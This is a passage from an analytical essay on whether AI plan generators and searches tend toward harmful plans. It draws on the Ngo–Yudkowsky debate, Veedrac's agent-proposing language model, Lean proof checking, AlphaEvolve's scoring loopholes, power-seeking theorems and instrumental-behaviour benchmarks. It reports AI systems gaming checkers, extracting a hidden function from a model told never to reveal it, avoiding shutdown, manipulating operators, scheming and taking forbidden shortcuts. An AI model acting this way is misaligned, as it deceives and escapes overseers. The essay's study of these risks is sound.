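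Yudkowsky points out that one line of code would make such a planner carry out its plans. This matters a great deal to anyone worried about theft, carelessness or the temptation to automate, but less to an official reading a printed plan from a planner to which nobody has added that line.

Ngo also made the more modest suggestion that training might affect the balance between cooperative and manipulative planning, though he accepted that they are not fundamentally different activities. A system might spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing microscopic machines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. To be safe, he argued, it would have to spend so little time on this that it never finishes the thought.

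Later Ngo asked how much an AI that designs machines would gain in training from learning to model people, compared with learning to design better machines. If it gained little, training might not teach it much about people. Yudkowsky replied that the abilities humans evolved for making stone tools and outwitting each other also turned out to work for physics, so humans could build nuclear power stations even though evolution had never rewarded them for it. In the same way, an AI might be able to manipulate people even if nobody had rewarded it for that.

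Researchers can at least test Ngo's question by training systems in different ways and measuring what carries over. Yudkowsky's 1% reply seems strongest for designs that no reader can understand. A planner has less room to manipulate readers through a hospital plan, although a long plan with technical appendices may give it enough.

### A text predictor that proposes an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, describes a hypothetical planner with almost nothing that could count as a goal. The planner is a language model, a system that predicts text. It keeps no memories, has no information about the current date, and can do only the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thinking at a time. It answers questions well because its developers trained it to, and it has no other aims.

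A user asks a language model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and it replies with a short script that prompts a language model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for a program to carry out each idea, and runs all the programs. The script is a small agent that acts to achieve a goal. The language model could suggest the script without any hidden motive, because it only needed to recognise that such scripts exist and might work.

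In the story, the user reads the script, understands it and decides not to run it, because it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders. If the user had run it, Veedrac writes, the script might have crashed or been a nuisance. In the worst case, the programs it starts begin to coordinate with each other, copy themselves and improve themselves, and they end up killing everyone in pursuit of paperclips.

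That version depends on many things going right with the script. Veedrac points out that the script calls a program whose name the model made up. As printed, it also misspells a variable, so each request for code would omit the idea the code was meant to implement. But the more modest point, that a system that never acts can still recommend something that will act, does not depend on the swarm.

For the ministry, this could be a step that gives an AI agent a login to every hospital's systems and tells it to adjust the lists until the average wait has halved. The officials had kept the plan generator away from those systems, which looked like their most dependable safeguard, but carrying out this step would give another AI the same access. The step is written down, so they can remove it. In 2022 a proposal like this might have made most readers stop and think, but now that coding assistants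 routinely run commands in a loop, an official could easily approve it without much thought.

Veedrac concedes that the refusal in the story counts in favour of systems without goals, because refusing would be much harder if an intelligent agent were "actively optimising for you to run it". The same difference separates an omission from a trap. Veedrac argues that danger remains even after people have removed the agent's motives, which is compatible with there being less danger.

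Veedrac also doubts that people can keep refusing. If they forbid the model to call itself, it suggests using a different model. If they ask only for advice about running a paperclip factory, it helps them invent self-replicating machines, which somebody could misuse. If they restrict it to ordinary technology, it helps them build better computers, which another group uses to build a dangerous AI. In the last case, people understood and freely chose every step. As with Wentworth's fusion plant, the harm comes from what the result makes possible for others, and a reviewer who checks only whether the plan will work is likely to miss it.

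One commenter complained that the essay starts from a strong intuition and then presents elaborations of it as an argument. They objected in particular to the idea that agency is independent of optimization power, which they thought was clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms. The story gives this objection some support. On its own, the language model produces a shopping tip and a faulty script. The frightening results appear only after the script runs the model in a loop, so the system becomes much stronger by becoming an agent. Veedrac's example shows that a system without goals can propose an agent, but it does not support the essay's much broader claim that all models, whatever they start out as, will end up killing people with agents.

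The officials' choice has a different effect on each kind of harm:

| Source of harm | Example | What human selection can do | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission from a pure search | A plan shortens the average wait by closing patients' files | Remove any harm that officials notice or think to ask about | Harm that depends on facts outside the plan or on questions nobody asks |
| Trap from a planner with its own goals | A planner picks a harmful plan because it expects officials to miss the harm | Block the proposals where the planner has misjudged its readers | The harms that officials are worst at spotting |
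| Search-time harm | An AI opens patient records with a password it has found | Nothing, because the damage comes before the choice | All of it, unless people limit the AI's access before the search begins |

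## Which tasks need a search over the whole world

The argument's first premise is about tasks that need a strong search over real-world consequences. A search for a hospital plan must account for patients, staff and budgets, while a chess program searches only board positions. How much the premise matters depends on which useful tasks are like hospital planning and which are like chess.

### From chess to the galaxy

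Ngo's comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* listed nine tasks. The seven between chess and the galaxy were writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, and solving the alignment problem. He thought the poem was very likely an exception to Wentworth's argument, in addition to chess and the Riemann hypothesis. That left five tasks in doubt, from the billion-dollar company to the alignment problem.

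Ngo accepted that curing cancer takes a lot of agency when humans do it. But humans are poor at many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why computers beat them easily at chess. He saw no reason why a system with less agency than humans couldn't also beat them at cancer research.

The tasks on the list are not strictly ordered from safe to dangerous. Another commenter pointed out that if a poem is judged by whether people call it Shakespearean, manipulating the public might be easier than writing well. The commenter did not expect this, but found it hard to be sure.

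Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, doubted that even chess was a safe task to give an AI. He argued that chess programs behave well because programmers can describe every possible move and give the program no means of doing anything else. A person told to win at chess would get a copy of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, rather than study the game. Mowshowitz thought that a powerful, fully general AI told to become the best at chess would at some point start gathering resources, and might kill its opponents. Another commenter imagined an oracle that ranks its advice by how likely it is to work, and tells a player to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realises that the player knows about an affair and deliberately loses.

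Ngo agreed with nearly everything Mowshowitz had written, but thought he had answered a different question. In Ngo's view, a highly intelligent and agentic AI would probably do undesirable things when given almost any task, so its behaviour on a task is little evidence about that task. Ngo wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be. He compared this to asking, while watching evolution, whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. They had not, because human intelligence is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. An AI might have the opposite strengths. Ngo expected this difference to stop mattering once AI systems became general enough, but thought it might last long enough to be useful.

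Commenters on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* also tried to explain what makes chess different. Garrett Baker suggested that a task would be safer if people could either state their goal completely within the part of the world that the AI can model, as they can for chess, or verify that the AI's proposed actions have no disastrous effects.

Soares added that plans for the real world are often too big to write out beforehand. A full plan for a series of biology experiments would need a branch for every result, and ten experiments with ten possible results each give ten billion branches. A practical plan therefore leaves many decisions to a person or system that reasons as the results come in. A mathematical proof needs no branches, because nothing happens between its lines that could change what follows.

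In his 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky conceded that an AI might be able to prove a hard theorem without understanding mathematics as people do. He imagined aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory. He and Ngo agreed that people might then have a way to save the world. People could try to build what Yudkowsky called a "shallow mind", which would memorise an enormous number of proof patterns and search deeply through them. Yudkowsky was not sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out. He denied that this task had much in common with asking an AI to help solve alignment.

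### The Riemann hypothesis and other proofs

In November 2026 AI solved the third problem on Ngo's list, the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero, and it limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) recounts that the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic discovered the proof while working with Claude. He released it without a paper, as code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

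AI also settled two major questions in theoretical computer science that autumn. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes the refutation, whose proof Lean had checked. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) notes that these proofs also came with Lean versions.

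Ngo guessed correctly that solving the Riemann hypothesis would not require a plan for acquiring money or power, even though the problem had been open for 167 years. So a task can be extremely hard without needing a search over real-world consequences. A search for a proof goes through logical steps, whose validity does not depend on facts about budgets or people.

This evidence has limits. Claude is a general-purpose model, not the shallow mathematical mind Yudkowsky meant, so Mowshowitz's worry about general systems still applies to it. Solving one hard problem safely also does not refute the first premise, which is only about *some* tasks. But the proofs do undermine any attempt to identify the dangerous tasks by difficulty alone.

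Another advantage of mathematics is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) calls this the "generator-verifier gap". Its problems require hard discoveries, but an ordinary program can check each proposed solution. Baker's second condition requires something similar for actions.

### What a proof checker guarantees

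*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. In Lean, a small program called the kernel must accept every step.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the requirement for a proof π of a theorem *T* as:

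Verifier(π, *T*) = 1

Nothing in this formula depends on where π came from. If the checker works properly, a proof from an AI with hostile goals establishes the theorem just as well as one from an honest mathematician. The AI gains nothing by predicting what human readers will miss, because the result does not depend on what they notice.

The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long. A person who read one line every ten seconds would need about 24 working years to finish it. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, describes researchers using Lean to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation of it. Mathematicians can therefore know that a theorem is true before they learn why.

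People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The post gives a short Lean version that looks right but also allows zero, which makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove instead of false would be worse, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

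Even a correct Lean statement may cover less than the paper it comes with. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. The Xena post makes clear that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it did.

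People settled the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the search for a proof began. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added the statement to Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, so the search could not influence what counted as success. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers then checked the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof. In case the original code was malicious, they checked an exported copy that could not run as a program.

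Proof checkers can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this unless explicitly asked to, but he still built a new checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement. Volunteers used it on the Riemann proof. Improving a checker makes every later proof more trustworthy, not only one about the Riemann hypothesis, whereas an official who has carefully read one hospital plan has to start again with the next.

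Checking a proof also does not rule out harm during the search, because the proof would still pass if the AI had broken into a university's computers to find it.

### Correct results that can do harm

Publishing true mathematics can be dangerous. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

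The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They also plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. A proof checker could not have made these decisions, because it accepts any correct proof, including a proof that a code is breakable.

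Human selection helped here because the companies saw the results first and could keep them from attackers. But Anthropic and OpenAI point out that other laboratories are doing such research, and anyone else who finds the same weaknesses can choose not to withhold them. So Ngo's guess about the Riemann hypothesis does not extend to mathematics as a whole. Some proofs would be very useful to people who want to do harm, even though finding them may not require a search over the world.

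### Flaws in AlphaEvolve's scoring programs

A search is harder to trust when its checker tests only part of what people want. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve provides several examples. It keeps a collection of programs that attempt a problem, and its checker, a scoring program, rates them. A language model repeatedly rewrites some of the best, and the checker rates the new versions.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem.

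One kind of loophole came from replacing a condition that must hold everywhere with a test at selected points. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the scoring program checks it only at whole numbers. The function (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) passes because it is zero at 1 and 2 and positive at every other whole number, but it equals −0.25 at 1.5. A human might never submit such a function, but a search that tries thousands of candidates will find one if breaking the rule between the test points improves the score.

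Another loophole appeared in a game where AlphaEvolve's programs had to guess a hidden mathematical function. They earned 1,000 units for each correct answer. They could spend 1 unit to see the function's value at a point, or 10 units to ask a simple question of a language model that knew the function. The researchers had told this model never to reveal the function completely. Scoring each program required hundreds of the model's answers, so the researchers used a very cheap model.

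At first, AlphaEvolve produced programs that asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Then it found a wording that sometimes led the model to begin its answer by writing out the function. After that, the best programs were the ones that got the model to reveal the function most quickly. The researchers fixed this by allowing only "yes" or "no" and treating any other reply as "yes". Even with this fix, the cheap model often got difficult questions wrong.

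As with the evolved circuits, nothing in these cases required AlphaEvolve to have aims beyond its score. In another experiment, the researchers gave it a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They asked for a method that worked on square grids of every size, but scored the programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 2,025 (45 × 45). AlphaEvolve found the best possible tiling for all of those grids, but its performance was inconsistent on other sizes, which didn't count towards the score.

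According to *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the search can try anything once the checker is correct, from fixed patterns to random changes. The mathematician's job is to make sure that a high score reflects the intended mathematics.

Researchers can sometimes build a checker that errs only on the safe side. Georgiev and colleagues did this for a three-dimensional version of the "moving sofa" problem, which asks for the largest object that can get round the corners of a corridor. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the researchers' program started with a sofa that filled the corridor and kept only the parts that were certain to stay inside it along the whole path. The resulting sofa was guaranteed to fit and to have a volume of at least 1.81, although the researchers estimated the true figure at 1.84.

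### What a complete checker for a hospital plan would need

The ministry would need a similar guarantee for its patients. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases such a guarantee on a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's output affects the world, and a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to prove that the output meets the specification, or at least to put a numerical bound on the risk that it doesn't.

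For the ministry, the safety specification might be that no patient who still needs treatment loses their place. The world model would describe how patients, staff and hospitals might respond to each step. The verifier would try to prove that the plan meets the specification however they respond.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky had listed modelling human psychology "in tremendous detail" among the more dangerous tasks for an AI. Relying on an AI that could predict people closely for the ministry's checker would therefore bring back much of the danger that makes a real-world search more worrying than a search for proofs.

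Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model can list the different things each person might do, rather than predict exactly what they will do. The verifier can then require the plan to be safe in every case. For each of the 20 patients who have waited longest, the model only needs to include two possibilities, that the patient replies to a text message or does not. This gives 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. The list-cleaning plan fails in any combination where a patient who needs treatment does not reply, so the verifier would reject step nineteen even if no official had noticed it.

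This would be a real improvement on asking officials to read the plan, but the guarantee would not cover every case. If the model includes the case where every nurse resigns on the same day, no plan will pass, so somebody has to decide which cases to leave out.

The specification can leave things out too. Suppose it forbids hospitals to close a file without a doctor's approval. Hospitals could still lower their average wait, as the epidemic did, by adding thousands of healthy people to the lists for routine check-ups. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. A rule about closing files is at level 3, which covers hand-written specifications of a limited property. The officials' reading of the plan is closest to level 1, where human judges rely on their general intuitions.

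A safety specification also differs from an objective such as "make the average wait as short as possible". Dalrymple and colleagues require that it be possible to satisfy the specification completely, and once a plan does so, further searching can't improve on it in that respect. This guards against extreme solutions only in what the specification covers. The ministry would still want shorter waits, and a search for them could lead to extremes in whatever the specification omits.

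The guarantee is also only as good as the world model. In a simple case, suppose that the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier proves that a plan is safe for *n* steps. The plan will then be safe in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the ministry's model has a 1% chance of being wrong each week, a proof covering one year guarantees safety with a probability of only about 59%. Reducing the weekly error to 0.1% raises this to 95%. The ministry would also have to know ε, and it may not be able to estimate ε from past records, because a plan that changes how hospitals work can make those records unreliable for prediction. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, in which a self-driving car's million safe miles may be weak evidence of future safety if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to the cars.

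Dalrymple and colleagues respond to critics who think the world is too complex to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, whether or not anybody writes them down. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans against humanity, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That last argument seems a weaker answer for the ministry, because an AI might make good predictions about hospitals using a model that no official or verifier can understand.

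Later work tries to close this gap. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn to predict their surroundings while building a simplified symbolic version that a program can analyse. This would help the ministry only if somebody measured how far the simplified version departs from real hospitals, including those that have adopted the new plan. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe to use. Errors can also enter through the data, the scoring of plans or the way people carry out the plans, and later updates to the model can preserve those errors.

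People can use partial checkers before a complete one exists. A program can already confirm that no radiographer is scheduled at two hospitals on the same evening, or that the list software cannot close a file without a doctor's approval. The officials still have to judge whether busy doctors will read each file before approving its closure, because the program cannot confirm that.

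## Whether most plans that succeed are harmful

Without a complete checker, officials need to estimate how many of the plans that reach them are probably dangerous. The argument's second premise is that most plans that succeed at very hard tasks gather resources, remove obstacles or damage things the objective omits. There are far too many plans to list and count, so defenders of the premise rely on a thought experiment and on theorems about agents with random goals. Researchers have also begun to look for such behaviour in language models.

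### A plan drawn at random

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the thought experiment in April 2023, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Someone draws a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that could be written in some formal language. They know only that carrying it out would achieve a "superhumanly ambitious technological goal", such as a fast whole-brain emulation (a computer simulation of a human brain). Bensinger thinks that pressing a button to execute the plan would very probably kill everyone.

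He gives three reasons. The task is so hard that succeeding at it usually means gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes steps that take control of as many resources as possible and eliminate threats. Finally, people's bodies, food, water, air and sunlight are resources, and people are a potential threat because they could build a rival AI.

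The first reason seems the weakest, since gaining a dangerous ability is different from using it. The other two depend on how much the extra resources help. Controlling every hospital's budget might well help to halve waiting times, but controlling the world's sunlight would not. In Bensinger's example, even enormous resources might improve the odds of achieving the goal, and he claims only that the vast majority of successful plans for such goals are deadly.

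He needs a further claim to connect this with AI. He thinks machine learning is on track to produce things that are more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of people like the mathematician John von Neumann. In a footnote he concedes that neither comparison fits machine learning particularly well. He argues that people usually trust plans because the plans are weak or because human brains produced them, and he expects neither reason to apply to advanced AI.

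### How the weighting changes the answer

Suppose that harmful successful plans outnumber harmless ones by 999 to 1, and that a plan generator gives each harmful plan *w* times the weight of a harmless one. The chance that a successful plan drawn from this generator is harmful is:

999*w* / (999*w* + 1)

If *w* is 1, so that every plan is equally likely, the chance of a harmful plan is 99.9%. It falls to 50% if *w* is 1/999, and to about 1% if *w* is 1/100,000. The set of plans is the same in all three cases, so even a perfect count of the harmful ones would not settle the main question of how large *w* is for the AI systems people build.

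One way to estimate the chance that a successful plan is harmful is to weight plans by length, usually by halving a plan's weight for each extra binary digit. If protecting patients adds 10 digits to a plan, a harmless plan gets 1/1,024 of the weight of a harmful one, and the chance of harm rises to about 99.9999%. Wentworth expected something like this when he argued that resource-gathering takes little space to describe and human values take a lot.

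But a step that seizes resources also makes a plan longer, and longer plans get less weight. One reader of Bensinger's essay did not see why requiring a plan to succeed would make deadly plans dominate. If the takeover step adds 10 digits, it has to make the plan more than 1,000 times as likely to work to make up for the lost weight. It could do that if the shorter plan would work only once in a million attempts, but not if the shorter plan would already work half the time, as a plan for evening scans might. Bensinger's argument is therefore much stronger for whole-brain emulation than for hospital queues.

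Real plan generators do not weight plans by length alone. They write some kinds of plan more readily than others, and some kinds work more often:

odds of harm among working plans = odds of harm among drafts × (success rate of harmful drafts ÷ success rate of harmless drafts)

Suppose a generator writes one harmful draft for every 100,000 harmless ones. On an ordinary task, harmful drafts might work twice as often as harmless ones, so there would be one harmful working draft for every 50,000 harmless ones. On an extremely hard task, harmless drafts might work once in 10 million attempts and harmful ones once in 100. A working draft would then be as likely to be harmful as harmless, even though the generator writes harmful drafts no more often than before. These figures are invented, but they show why a generator's good record on easy tasks may be poor evidence about hard ones.

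### What training favours

One critic commented on Bensinger's essay that anybody can describe any plan generator as a random draw with some set of weights. To reach his conclusion, Bensinger would have to say what the weights are and how they differ from those of human planners.

Developers train neural networks with methods such as stochastic gradient descent, which changes a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. Several commenters thought this favours simple networks. One added that favouring simple networks is very different from favouring short plans. A network with a simple and accurate picture of how hospitals work might write a long, conventional plan.

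Another commenter suggested a better version of Bensinger's claim, arguing that human biology and culture give human plans unusual features that neural networks' plans will lack, so their plans will differ from ours more than any two people's plans differ from each other. The critics replied that language models pick up human ways of thinking by learning from human writing. Bensinger had partly answered this in the essay, where he wrote that a system can predict people without resembling them, just as it can predict clouds without being one. This shows that a language model could plan very differently from a person, but not that it will.

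*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticizes a similar argument about goals. Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI risk, had considered whether training might produce "schemers", AI systems that hide their real aims while pursuing power. The argument is that many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme and few would make it do what its developers want, so one might expect training to produce a schemer.

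Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two four-digit numbers, which have 19,999 possible answers. Nearly all the functions that get the 992 right get most of the others wrong, but trained networks still learn to add. Researchers have also deliberately made networks that do well on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training doesn't produce these networks, even though they are often close to the good ones it finds.

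In terms of the formula, this is a case where bad results vastly outnumber good ones, but *w* is so small that training hardly ever produces the bad ones. Belrose and Pope blame the mistake on the principle of indifference, the rule of treating all possibilities as equally likely unless there is a reason not to. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each side equally often. It gives silly answers elsewhere, for example that any event has a 50% chance because it either happens or doesn't.

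Some respondents objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Many more settings of a network's internal numbers produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting the settings predicts that networks will learn to add. On this view, arguments from counting and from simplicity are the same. Another participant asked what counting adds once each possibility is weighted by its probability. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but one can still be confident that its chance of landing heads is near 60%.

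The same participant cited a game in which an AI learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds fixed the problem. Many stranger rules would also have fitted the new training rounds, but the AI learned the intended one.

This is good evidence against counting plans without weighting them. It is weaker evidence about superhuman plans, because developers can move a coin and see what happens, but they can't give an AI practice at safely inventing whole-brain emulation.

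Belrose and Pope also describe a hospital system that asks a language model for many operation plans, scores each by its chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. They expect that even with a huge number of plans to choose from, the system would pick something like cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than blackmailing the hospital's administrator or hacking its own scoring program. If they are right, strong selection need not lead to a grab for power. But such a plan would still harm patients who need surgery, so the example supports the part of the second premise about omissions.

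### Theorems about random goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the idea of instrumental subgoals a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad explains their results and disputes the conclusions others have drawn from them.

In the model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Let *R*(*s*) be the reward for being in state *s*, and *V\**(*s*) the largest total reward that an agent starting there can get. The power of state *s* is:

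Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The average is over all the rewards the agent might have. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent that has shut down for good stays in one state forever, so the formula gives it a power of 1/2. An agent that can move to any one of three states and stay there will pick the state with the highest reward, so the formula gives it a power of 3/4.

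Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power for "most" reward functions. By "most" they mean that if any set of rewards is shuffled among the states, at least as many shuffles favour the state with more options as favour the one with fewer. They also prove that moving towards more options tends to be the best choice. For instance, if shutdown is one of four possible end states, it has the highest reward in only a quarter of the shuffles, so most agents maximizing these rewards would avoid it.

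Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is a long way from taking over the world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. Dreamland has more options than anywhere else, so the theorem implies that most agents would go there and stay. If that is correct, adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to remove the danger. But a clever agent might notice that one way of counting sheep is much like another, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

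His other objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so what it would do with shuffled rewards reveals little about its behaviour. Similarly, he argues that more money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia is likely to do if her desires are chosen at random. Gallow finds that Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and give her more choices later, but has no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or gathering resources. The bias against chance can be small. In one example with three acts, Sia has about a 38% chance of choosing the first, 33% the second and 29% the third.

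Gallow shows that in a single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer any act to another as the reverse. A commenter replied that nearly all the best sequences of actions could still begin in the same way. Suppose the ministry has 10 complete plans, each equally likely to be the best, and nine begin by setting up the national body. There is then a 90% chance that the best plan starts with central control. In an online discussion, Gallow accepted that an early choice appears in more plans if it opens up more options. But such choices also leave more to chance, which counts against them, and Gallow did not know which effect would be larger.

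Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

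Few real choices are like that, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what such agents will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the rest at 1/6. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should take the first option, which avoids that outcome for certain, because the second leaves a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, because its chance of success is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which option gives the agent more useful power therefore depends on its goals.

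This problem matters less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal. Tarsney expects the theory to predict much less in a world where even the strongest agents face serious rivals and seeking power is risky. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random.

The second premise is about all the plans that would achieve a given goal, whereas these theorems are about what one agent would do when the goal is left open. They support the idea that options and resources are useful for many purposes, so a plan like the ministry's central-control plan should not be surprising. But they do not show what share of the plans that would halve waiting times would be harmful, and the ministry did not choose that goal at random.

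There is also reason to expect subgoals to be milder than final goals. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2025 that a subgoal serving a larger plan tends to leave room for the plan's other parts. For example, if the national body took so much money from one hospital that its radiographers left, that hospital would have no evening scans. A planner that ignored such conflicts would produce plans that fail. This tendency protects whatever the rest of the plan needs, including radiographers, but not the 20 patients who have waited longest, because the list-cleaning plan works better without them.

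### Subgoals in what language models write

In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks, in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. The tasks test whether a language model's answers include acts such as evading shutdown, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour or deceiving people.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used these tasks to test 16 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as instrumental behaviour.

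| Stage of training | Answers counted as instrumental |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 19 of 76 (25.0%) |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 29 of 76 (38.2%) |
| Step 200 of training on problems with checkable answers | 35 of 76 (46.1%) |
| Final version | 9 of 76 (11.8%) |

Each task had the same possible answers at every stage, and only the model's weighting of them changed. This directly shows that training affects *w* and can push it either way. A larger model from the same family also improved, from 35.5% after learning from example answers to 22.4% in its final version.

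The exact percentages are less reliable. When Alparslan and colleagues had a second model judge the same answers, its judgments matched GPT-4o's only 69% of the time on average, and only 55% at the peak. Some of the tasks also come close to requiring bad behaviour. In one, the model has to explain how it would handle climate sceptics at a conference and include steps that people might not notice, so a sly step in its answer may just mean that it followed the instructions.

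*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) measures this sensitivity. It adds a short ending to each prompt, either for or against such strategies, and compares how often the answers propose or endorse them. This tests how easily a user can steer the model, whereas the ministry would mostly want to know what the model proposes when nobody has steered it.

### When the ordinary route is blocked

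In other tests, researchers give a model tools and watch what it does. Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put leading models in charge of a simulated Linux computer system. After correcting for errors by the AI judge, they estimated that each model sought power in 0 to about 5% of cases. When they told models to seek power, the test detected it every time, so the low figures are unlikely to result from missing obvious cases. They found more pronounced problems with models gaming the stated goal and resisting changes to it.

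In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested models in conditions closer to those of a hard task. They gave 10 models seven office-style jobs, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut, and varied the circumstances in eight ways. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

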